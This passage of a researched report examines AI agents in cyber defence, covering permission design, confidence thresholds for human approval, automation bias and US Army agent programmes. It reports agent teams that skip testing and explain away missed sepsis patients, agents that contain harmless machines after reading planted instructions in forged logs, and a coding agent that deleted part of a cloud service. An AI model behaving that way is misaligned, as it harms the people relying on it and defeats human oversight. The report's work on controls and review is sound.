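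An agent's permissions can be narrower still. The model that Koutidis and colleagues tested can only choose an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supply the target. Ordinary software checks the target's format and builds the command. This design would have stopped the request with the wrong process identifier, but it would not have stopped the agent from blocking the company's own payroll server, whose address also has a valid format. The list leaves out patching, which Koutidis and colleagues would allow only with a longer list or human approval.

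If every agent shares one administrator password, an attacker who steals it gains all of their powers, and staff cannot tell from the logs which agent did what. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, so that staff can cancel one agent's access without stopping the others. Systems also need to check permissions at each action, because a system that checks them only at startup can keep accepting a permission that staff have since withdrawn.

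At the parcel company, the work might be divided like this:

| Agent | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Read logs and propose an action from a fixed list | Change anything |
| Checker | Compare the proposal with policy and with a second source of evidence, then accept or reject it | Propose or carry out actions |
| Containment agent | Isolate office laptops after the checker accepts | Read raw logs or isolate servers |
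| Patching agent | Install patches signed by the software's maker | Write to other files or change logs |

With this division, the agent that reads the attacker's text cannot change the network. An attacker can still get a laptop isolated by misleading both the investigator and the checker, which is easier if both use the same model and read the same log. The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderately risky actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out using agents to patch or isolate most of the important servers.

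### Why agents in teams check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents often paid less attention to safety than a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to meet both requirements. In the teams, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

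With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Therefore, neither a model's general ability nor its record on one task shows how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

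Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Agents finished their own parts, but the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data. When agents did notice missed patients, they more often explained the problem away or left it to someone else. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of five models.

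The researchers tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task |
| Agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Unreliable |
| Every agent is told that it is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
| The manager writes a document of safety requirements | Small and inconsistent improvement |
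| One agent becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three of five models on the sepsis task, less consistently elsewhere |
| A safety lead and a safety document together | Close to a single agent in nearly every case |

The combination worked least well with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where the team remained 8 points behind. In separate consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead also brought teams to or above the single agent's level.

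The study used only Claude models and had no cybersecurity tasks, but the same lapse could occur in a remediation team. For example, the containment agent might isolate the server and the patching agent might close the flaw, but neither might check whether the backdoor is still there. One agent should therefore be responsible for the final state of the machine. It should repeat the attack and test the service before anyone closes the incident.

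However, the safety lead in the study could change every file, and security agencies advise against such broad power. A lead that could test everything and halt the job, but had to ask other agents to make repairs, would be safer, though it might not work as well. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents report safety concerns to a manager who could read the files but not edit them, and this did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

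### Whether people do better

People make all of these mistakes too. Employees type passwords into fake websites, and help desks reset passwords for strangers who tell a convincing story. Koutidis and colleagues cite several field studies of security analysts who spend much of their time on false alarms. An agent that was fooled by one in ten forged logs might still be better than a tired analyst on a night shift.

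At least one study has directly compared the mistakes people and agents make when no one is deceiving them. On the Swedish cyber range, five people facing the same attacks as the learned agents did far less damage with their own defensive actions. No published study seems to have given people and agents the same forged evidence. Pandey and Bhujang, Shah, and Koutidis and colleagues all tested models without a human comparison group, so their success rates cannot show whether an agent would be easier or harder to fool than the analyst it replaced.

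A human analyst would probably see through some tricks that fool an agent, but not all of them. She would immediately suspect a message from "the security team" inside a visitor's username, because she knows visitors choose their own usernames. Forged traffic from the payroll server could fool her as easily as it fools an agent, but she can phone the payroll department to check. She also makes only one decision at a time. If thousands of organisations use the same model, an attacker can buy access to it, practise in private until a forgery works, and then use that forgery against all of them.

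## Deciding which actions need human approval

Requiring approval gives a person the chance to stop an agent's mistake, but it also gives an intruder more time. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake and the delay would each do, which an organisation can estimate in advance for each kind of action. It also depends on how often reviewers notice mistakes. In the most relevant trial so far, professional analysts missed about half of an agent's false positives.

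### When acting at once is better

Suppose an agent proposes to isolate a machine, and let:

- p be the probability that the threat is real
- L be the loss avoided by acting now instead of after a review
- C be the cost of acting when there is no threat

Waiting does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting at once does harm only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Acting at once is better when:

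p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It varies enormously between machines, as two invented cases show:

| Machine | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Communications gateway | $10 million | $500,000 | 95% |

An employee loses a few hours' work if their laptop is isolated by mistake, but ransomware could spread from it while a person reviews the decision. Mistakenly cutting off a gateway that carries all messages between a headquarters and its field units could halt an operation.

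The 84% threshold for the parcel company's server comes from the same formula. A mistaken isolation did 32 points of harm, and acting an hour earlier on a real intrusion prevented a net 6 (10 points of damage minus 4 of lost service).

L depends on how long the review takes. If an analyst always answers within a minute, the delay might cost only $500 on average, which raises the laptop's threshold to 29%. A company with no analysts on duty at night could reasonably use a lower threshold during those hours.

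Applying a threshold as low as 0.4% requires some care. About 1% of the alerts from the parcel company's single detector were real, which is above the threshold, so if they all concerned laptops, the rule would isolate a machine for every alert and make about 1,000 mistakes a day. In the formula, each mistake costs $200 however many there are, but losing hundreds of laptops at once would stop the company's work. The formula also compares only two options and leaves out investigating the alert first. The AI system AIDA took about 13 seconds to investigate an alert, so it makes sense to run a check like that and then apply the threshold to the result.

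An undo function lowers C because it limits how long a mistake lasts. Suppose the gateway's operators can reconnect it within five minutes and send urgent messages by a backup route in the meantime. If that reduces C from $10 million to $100,000, the threshold falls from 95% to 17%. The lower threshold is safe only if someone is on duty to notice the mistake and the operators have practised reconnecting the gateway.

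### When the system's confidence is wrong

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that 90% of the alerts it rates at 90% turn out to be real. Poor calibration makes the threshold rule unreliable. Suppose a system reports 97% confidence in ten alerts about communications gateways, but only seven are real. It isolates all ten gateways because 97% is above the threshold. Isolating them avoids $3.5 million in losses but causes $30 million. The same overconfidence would do no harm with laptops, because the true rate of 70% is still far above their 0.4% threshold. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous for the actions with the highest thresholds.

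Expected calibration error, the usual measure, can miss this problem. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) computes it by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If 990 of 1,000 alerts are perfectly calibrated and the other ten are the gateway alerts, the error is only 0.0027, where 0 is perfect. A defender should check calibration separately for the alerts that trigger disruptive actions. In the study's tests, code that models rated at least 80% likely to be secure was secure far less often than that.

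Agents add a further difficulty because they work in many steps. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps, and its confidence is accurate. If the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if they never coincide, only 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this general point and reports tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The agents were also overconfident late in the runs, which averaging over all steps concealed. An approval rule for a remediation agent should therefore use the probability that the whole plan will work.

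An agent can also be right about the attack and wrong about the action. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four models 40 simulated incidents each, with 15 steps to investigate and contain an attacker who was still active. Some of the evidence contained planted instructions. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also contained harmless machines, accounts or domains:

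| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong-action incidents as a share of those in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint, and it first acted at about step 11, compared with about step 4 for GPT-5.2. But the last column shows that most of the models were about equally likely to include a mistake once they acted. Sonnet's error rate was lower largely because it took no containment action in more than a third of the incidents, all of which involved a real attack.

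Newer models may do better, but the result shows that p must be the probability that the specific action on the specific target is right. The agents checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of containment actions. Ordinary software could enforce this check by blocking any action for which the agent has not fetched such evidence.

Using one cut-off for every decision is also a mistake. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the same formula to the choice between sending an alert to an analyst and closing it. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. In the paper's simulation, one detector with a fixed 70% cut-off missed 32,490 attacks. With calibrated scores and the 9% threshold, it missed 2,286, while false positives rose from 9,285 to 20,396.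 The simulation changed the cut-off and the calibration together, so their separate effects are unknown, and no analysts took part.

### Sorting actions by reach and reversibility

Few organisations can put a reliable dollar figure on every action, but they usually know how many people it affects and how hard it is to reverse. These two facts largely determine C, and they give a workable default for each action:

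| How staff can undo it | One person affected | One service affected | Whole organisation affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one command, in minutes | Quarantine a file: acting without review. Isolate a laptop: human supervision | Block one type of connection to a server: human supervision | Cut off the communications gateway: human approval |
| With hours of work | Patch a laptop: human supervision | Patch the public web server: human approval | Patch every computer: human approval of the schedule |
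| Only from a backup, or never | Erase a laptop: human approval | Delete a database: approval from two people | Delete the backups: the agent has no access |

Actions on the gateway need human approval, even though the formula would let a system act alone above 95% confidence, because few owners could show that a stated confidence of 95% is accurate. An owner could still authorise action in advance for one narrow case, such as a known data-destroying program spreading through the gateway.

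Lazer and colleagues instead rank whole systems on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 4 is an agent that plans and learns continuously and is "hard to audit". The scale is useful for choosing a product, but a level 4 agent that can only quarantine files is less dangerous than a simple playbook that can erase disks.

Approving actions in advance also takes more trust with an agent than with a playbook. As Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out, an agent chooses among several permitted responses, so whoever approves those responses is trusting it to choose well.

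People may also write rules that are too permissive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote permission rules for an AI agent in advance and others approved its actions one at a time. Among the first 94 participants analysed, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A security team could reduce the risk by checking what its rules would have allowed in records of past incidents.

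### Controls for when the supervisor is too slow

Five controls support human supervision, and they differ in how much they depend on the supervisor's speed:

| Control | What it does | If events outpace the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Lets a person stop the agent from starting new actions | Comes too late for actions already taken |
| Undo | Returns a machine or account to its earlier state | Still works afterwards, for reversible actions |
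| Audit record | Shows what the agent did, on what evidence and with whose permission | Still works, but prevents nothing at the time |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions per hour | Still works, but also slows the response to a real attack |
| Automatic expiry | Ends a block or isolation after a set time | Still works, but can let an intruder back in |

Suppose a faulty agent isolates one machine every second, and its supervisor needs three minutes to notice the problem, understand it and press the kill switch. By then the agent has isolated 180 machines. A cap of five isolations an hour would have stopped it after five seconds. Without a cap, a 30-minute limit on each isolation would still have let every machine reconnect automatically.

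The kill switch also does not help when the agent does too little. If ransomware can encrypt a file server in two minutes and the agent has disabled the wrong account, a supervisor who needs three minutes to respond cannot save the server. In that case the organisation needs a stronger automatic response, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

A kill switch should let the agent finish or roll back its current job, because stopping halfway through a patch could leave a computer unable to start. It should cancel the agent's keys from a separate system, because a compromised agent could ignore a command to stop. Software can also trigger the switch automatically, for example when more than 20 machines lose contact within a minute. An intruder who learns of this trigger could set it off to disable the defence, so the trigger should also alert a person.

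Lohn and colleagues also suggest slowing the network down during an attack so that the supervisor can keep up. This lowers L in the threshold rule. At the parcel company, software could limit large outgoing transfers from the web server for ten minutes while the manager decides whether to isolate it. Customers could still track parcels, and an intruder would steal much less data. The limit would not help against a program that destroys files on the server.

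### How well reviewers catch mistakes

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The best evidence on security analysts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts judge 25 emails each. One group saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group saw neither. Bono changed the agent's verdict on two of each analyst's emails to make it wrong. The results were:

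| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called the email malicious | 88% judged it malicious | 82% |
| Wrongly called the email malicious | 54% judged it malicious | 48% |
| Wrongly called the email harmless | 46% judged it harmless | 17% |

Seeing a false "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss an attack. They had some reason to trust it, because the researchers had told them such verdicts were 95% correct. Seeing a false "malicious" verdict made no significant difference, but analysts in both groups got about half of those emails wrong.

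Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review emails the agent considers harmless, since they would probably agree with it. That saves time, but the control group caught 83% of the attacks among those emails. It would be better to give analysts a sample of the closed cases without showing them the agent's verdict.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of what approval adds to containment. Suppose an agent proposes 100 isolations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and reviewers perform as they did in the trial. They would stop about nine of the wrong isolations but also reject about ten of the right ones. With the laptop's figures, preventing nine mistakes saves about $1,800, while the delay in 80 real cases costs $4 million. With the gateway's figures, review saves about $92 million, while the delay costs $40 million, plus whatever harm follows from the ten real attacks that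 reviewers dismiss. Approval could therefore be worthwhile for the gateway even with mediocre reviewers, but it would not be for the laptop even with much better ones. The error rates are only a starting point, because judging an email is a different task from judging an isolation.

A reviewer may also be no more accurate than the agent. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an incident-response agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms, but these figures come from general operational data, not from the same cases. A less accurate reviewer can still help if they make different mistakes from the agent, for example because they know about scheduled maintenance.

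Outside cybersecurity, automation bias is often smaller among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little at stake. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public.

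*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who examined tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistake after good advice in 29. Time pressure made their errors larger but not more frequent. The experts gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have helped. A security team could copy this for its most important decisions by showing the analyst the evidence before the agent's proposal.

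### Too many requests

A reviewer's accuracy in a short experiment is also weak evidence of their accuracy hundreds of requests into a shift. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second reviewer gets used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get through. Adding approval steps can therefore make review weaker. Users of AI agents already skip review when there are too many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

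According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued for asking people to approve only uncertain or high-impact actions. An attacker can exploit fatigue by triggering many harmless requests before a harmful one.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can stop working long before anything visibly fails, so managers may not notice. High acceptance rates are hard to interpret. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent more than a year in a working security operations centre, building an AI companion with its analysts. The analysts reused its output in over 90% of the closing reports for cases where they had consulted it, and they trusted it more as they adapted it to their needs. The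 high reuse rate could mean that the output was good, that the analysts had stopped checking it, or some of both.

A direct way to test a reviewer is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer rejects. The software must prevent approved planted requests from affecting the network. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this test among several methods. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks, having them practise without AI, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from a quick approval. For example, a manager with a target for closing incidents should not also approve the agent's decision to close them.

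Military experience shows that requiring a person to confirm an action is not enough to prevent mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, in incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required the operator to confirm the target, and the operator did. Army training had relied on rote drills and encouraged trust in the system.

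The US Navy trained crews of its similar AEGIS system to rely more on their own judgement, but they made errors too. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under great stress, reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for operators, consistent design, and a review of the rules whenever the technology changes.

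### What a person can still add

The strongest reason to keep human approval for some actions is that people have information the software lacks. The manager at the parcel company may know about a big customer's plans, and a duty officer may know that a unit needs the gateway for the next 20 minutes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. It credits analysts with contextual judgement and with recognising threats unlike those in the AI's training data. The ability to recognise unfamiliar threats matters less when the threats are already known. The advantage in contextual judgement would also shrink if the organisation gave its agents access to calendars and operational plans, although a military headquarters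 may have good reasons not to.

Reviewers can use what they know only if they understand the proposed action. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's cyber research institute write that operators must be able to see why an agent acted before they can judge whether to intervene. A useful request would name the machine, the evidence, the people who would lose service and the way to reverse the action, whereas one that reads only "Isolate host 10.4.2.17?" gives an analyst almost nothing to check.

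Accountability is another reason to require human approval. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* argues that defenders must be able to trace each decision to a responsible person and to the reasons behind it. Lohn and colleagues add that when an autonomous defender fails, it may be unclear who is legally at fault. Human approval identifies who made the decision, but it adds little accountability if that person had four seconds to decide. For fast, routine actions, it is fairer to hold the manager who set the threshold responsible. The audit record should then show which version of the rules applied and who signed it.

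The case for a firm limit is strongest for irreversible actions. Axios cites a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent took part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours in December 2025, after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Lohn and colleagues list permanently wiping a user's computer among the risky actions. They ask, but do not settle, whether some actions should always need human authorisation. They recommend that policymakers set initial targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of the decisions it may take, but they give no numerical thresholds. These targets could change with the level of threat, much as US forces change their alert level. At the time of their 2023 report, companies were setting the limits themselves.

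The threshold rule supports a stricter answer than theirs for most irreversible actions. Once software has isolated an infected computer, erasing it immediately instead of an hour later usually prevents no further harm. L is then close to zero and the threshold close to 100%, so the agent should wait for a person. The main exception is a device that the defender is about to lose physically, such as a field radio that enemy troops will soon capture. Isolation would not protect the keys stored on it, and the unit may have no time to ask for approval. A commander could authorise an agent in advance to erase that radio, provided that the unit could still communicate if a false report of capture triggered the erasure.

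## Programmes and rules in military networks

AI agents search the US Army's network for intruders every day. As of October 2026, people oversaw all of this work. The Army wants agents that can stop an attack by themselves, and it has bought a pilot of such a system. The general who defends all of the Pentagon's networks supports automation but will not accept changes that he does not understand. US policy on autonomous weapons exempts cyber tools, so it does not settle whether these agents may act by themselves.

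### How defence networks differ from commercial ones

An army that loses its networks may be unable to move or supply its troops. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes soldiers training to defend such networks, which also control airfields and support medical care.

Armed forces keep classified information on separate networks with no ordinary internet connection. This blocks many attackers, but also patches and cloud services. Staff have to download a patch elsewhere, check it and transfer it by an approved route. A model hosted only in a public cloud cannot defend such a network, so the owner needs a copy on hardware inside it. An agent on one network cannot read alerts from another, even if the same intruder is attacking both.

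Much of the equipment on military networks is old. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September that the military checks the readiness of its tanks and ships but has not done the same for its networks in three decades, DefenseScoop reports. The networks therefore mix old and new machines, and an agent may need a different response for each. For example, an isolation command that works on a modern laptop has no effect on a machine too old to run the endpoint software.

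Soldiers have to be able to use new battlefield software under fire while developers keep sending security patches. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing the Army's new command software, said it would "take forever" to build the whole system and then take it apart for security scans. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), security teams instead scan each piece of software as they add it and for as long as it is in use. This finds flaws sooner, but a unit in combat still has to find time to install the fix.

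An enemy state can also plan its attacks years ahead. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that became public knowledge in May 2023, had got into so much American infrastructure that the government was still finding traces more than a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*. The case drew attention to "living off the land", which means attacking with programs already on the victim's computers. Defenders know the method well, but each step can look like routine administration. Such an intruder can wait for months and act on the first day of a war, when the defenders are busiest.

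### The exercise behind Project Griffin

On 27 April 2026, the U.S. Army brought 14 executives from technology and security companies to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike among the participants. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war. The enemy's AI attacks in waves and adapts to the Army's defences faster than people can respond.

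Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar, with no simulation of the battle, in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions. The exercise therefore collected expert opinion, much of it from companies that sell automated defences, and did not test whether agents would have stopped the attacks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with a list of 19 points, none of which was a product. The main point was that the Army had to decide how much risk it would accept from agents in different circumstances.

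Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's adviser on cyber matters, suggested that the Army might accept more risk from agents in a conflict than in peacetime. That is right for some machines and wrong for others. War can raise both the harm of a mistaken isolation and the loss from waiting, so the confidence threshold can move either way, as these invented figures show:

| Machine | Situation | Harm of a mistaken isolation | Loss from waiting | Confidence threshold |
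|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | Peace | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Payroll server | War | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Gateway to field units | Peace | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Gateway to field units | War | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

An agent needs different wartime settings for different systems. It should isolate the payroll server on much weaker evidence than in peacetime, because an intruder there could spread while analysts deal with other attacks. It should need stronger evidence than in peacetime to cut off the gateway, because troops' lives may depend on it.

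After the exercise, Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Project Griffin is to build agents that respond to attacks. Another extends Panoptic Junction, an existing monitoring tool, and the third uses agents to test the security of the Army's networks and suppliers.

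### What the Army wants IRON to do

The system that Project Griffin is meant to produce is IRON, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. It would work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. The Army's call for proposals in August, as summarised in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* and by DefenseScoop, implies a sequence like this:

1. The Army's sensors and security tools send IRON their alerts in near real time.
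2. IRON examines the context and judges whether each alert is a genuine threat or a false positive.
3. It compares its confidence with the threshold that administrators have set for each level of response.
4. If the confidence is high enough, it sends a command to a "policy enforcement point", a program that can carry the command out. Microsoft Defender is one example, and the device-management system Tychon is another.
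5. It opens or updates a service ticket that records the action.

The enforcement points come from the Pentagon's zero-trust approach, which assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network. NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* describes a central decision point that checks each access request against the rules and works with separate enforcement points. In IRON, this separation lets the Army replace the AI model without replacing the tools that isolate and patch its computers, and those tools can reject commands they do not recognise.

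IRON's commands cover seven functions, which DefenseScoop says range from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Intelligence Community News also mentions isolating computers. It makes sense for one system to coordinate these actions, because isolating a machine too early can prevent the patch from reaching it. Each action still needs its own threshold.

Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the thresholds by hand. They must also have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and an undo function that reverses commands already sent. As DefenseScoop describes it, the switch covers only the higher response tiers, so it may not stop a faulty agent from issuing a thousand low-tier firewall blocks. A cap on actions per hour would prevent that.

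Service tickets are a sensible choice of audit trail because staff already work from them. A user whose computer suddenly loses its connection will call the help desk, which can see that IRON was responsible. If the tickets also recorded IRON's confidence, a few months of them would show how well calibrated it is.

The proposals call for a system that acts automatically, but Pugh told the AFCEA conference that the agents would respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He also said that policy and legal questions remained.

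### A $2.6 million pilot

More than 100 companies applied for the Army pilot. The Army cut the list to ten, then to two, and in late October named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million. World Wide Technology is working with the firm Crogl to connect the agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Task Force Secure, a unit of Army Cyber Command, will run the system.

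The $2.6 million award is small even for research; Britain's programme on autonomous cyber defence cost more than £20 million over three years. It can pay for a trial on part of the network, but hardly for a system that defends the whole Army. The award came six months after the April exercise, which is quick for a military purchase, though the Army had talked after the exercise of piloting promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

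Running costs may decide how far the Army can extend IRON. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for cyber defence, warned companies against offering a cheap pilot followed by an expensive service. He also asked for help in limiting token costs, the fees for each piece of text a language model processes. The research system AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert. At that price, investigating a million alerts a day would cost $110,000 daily, about $40 million a year, and would use up the pilot's budget in 24 days. The Army will need cheaper filters to remove most alerts before a language model processes the rest.

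### Panoptic Junction's move from detection to action

Panoptic Junction is further along than IRON, but so far it has mainly been a detection tool. It takes information about how each system is built from eMASS, the Pentagon's database for authorising IT systems, and combines it with intelligence about attackers to identify the threats that matter most to a given part of the network. A second set of AI functions then searches the event logs for signs of those threats. For example, if a system relies on an old remote-access program that a hostile group is known to exploit, the tool can concentrate on that program's logs.

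*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) reports that Army Cyber Command's tool detected malicious activity with an 87% success rate in the prototype phase. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of the command, told DefenseScoop that anything the tool missed was either an unsuccessful attack or behaviour that could count as benign. That is reassuring if true, but the command was judging its own tool. An unsuccessful attack can also matter, because it shows that someone is trying to get in.

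Neither account gives the false-positive rate, which matters far more once the tool can act. One aim of the 12-month pilot that followed the prototype was to reduce false positives.

Pugh now wants Panoptic Junction to act on the threats it finds and to work with agents that deceive attackers. The April exercise also explored how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Decoy servers have an advantage over isolation because nobody does real work on them, so a mistake there interrupts no one.

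The link to eMASS could also help an agent decide how to act. An agent that can look up a server's purpose can predict who will lose service if it isolates the machine. But an administrator may have changed the machine since its owner documented the system, so the agent should check the live network before relying on the record for any disruptive action.

In July 2025, Roman described Army Cyber Command's plan to progress from AI that assists people to semi-autonomous agents by 2033. The command has since moved faster than the plan suggests. After the exercise in April 2026, Eubank said that AI developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

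### How Task Force Lexington trains agents

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build its own agents. Within about 45 days, the group of about ten had trained agents that copied human workflows. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that by August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network daily. Eubank said the command had avoided the big AI companies' most advanced models, partly because of token costs.

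The task force trains agents much as it would train recruits. Each agent is assigned one of the Army's existing cyber roles, such as host analyst, who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that the agent has a qualification record like a soldier's and must meet the same standard. The agent then goes on a mission while a person watches. When it makes a mistake, staff show it the right way and it retrains.

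AI agents carry out their first missions in a sandbox. Those that do well move to the Army's real network, and US Army Cyber Command relaxes their limits in steps. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Eubank said in October that all work still had a human in the loop and no agent had strayed from its instructions.

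Ceder writes that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily, but it is unclear whether a person also approves each action, as human approval in the strict sense requires. If the daily meeting is the main check, the agents work without review for most of the day. That may be acceptable for agents that only search logs, but not for agents that isolate machines.

Loosening limits in steps is sound if the board counts mistakes separately for each kind of action. An agent with a good record of finding suspicious files has not shown that it can choose which server to disconnect. By a common statistical rule, an agent that has made no errors in n independent trials could still have an error rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 300 perfect trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one mistake in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free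 trials, which would be feasible only in a sandbox or for a very routine action.

Retraining an agent to correct one mistake can change how it behaves elsewhere, so the corrected agent should repeat the tests that the earlier version passed. A human standard is also an incomplete test for an agent. The exam for human analysts doesn't test whether they would obey an instruction hidden in a log file, because a qualified soldier will not, but an agent might.

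Eubank said an agent finished in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. Neither Ceder nor DefenseScoop gives an error rate for the agents, which would be more useful than their speed for deciding what the agents may do on their own.

### Stanton's objection

The Army's argument for letting agents act is speed. Eubank called it "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster when AI can find and attack flaws more quickly than people can fix them. He also said the Army will fall further behind if AI only assists people. Pugh thinks the Army already uses AI well for detection and now needs to use it for response.

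Stanton agrees about the threat, and said in September that the number of zero-day flaws had risen tenfold and that the military has to automate its cyber work. But he is responsible for networks that all the services share, and he pointed out that an infantryman in contact with the enemy may be using a radio at the far end of one. If an agent makes a configuration change that Stanton does not understand, it might cut that soldier off, which he called "an unacceptable risk".

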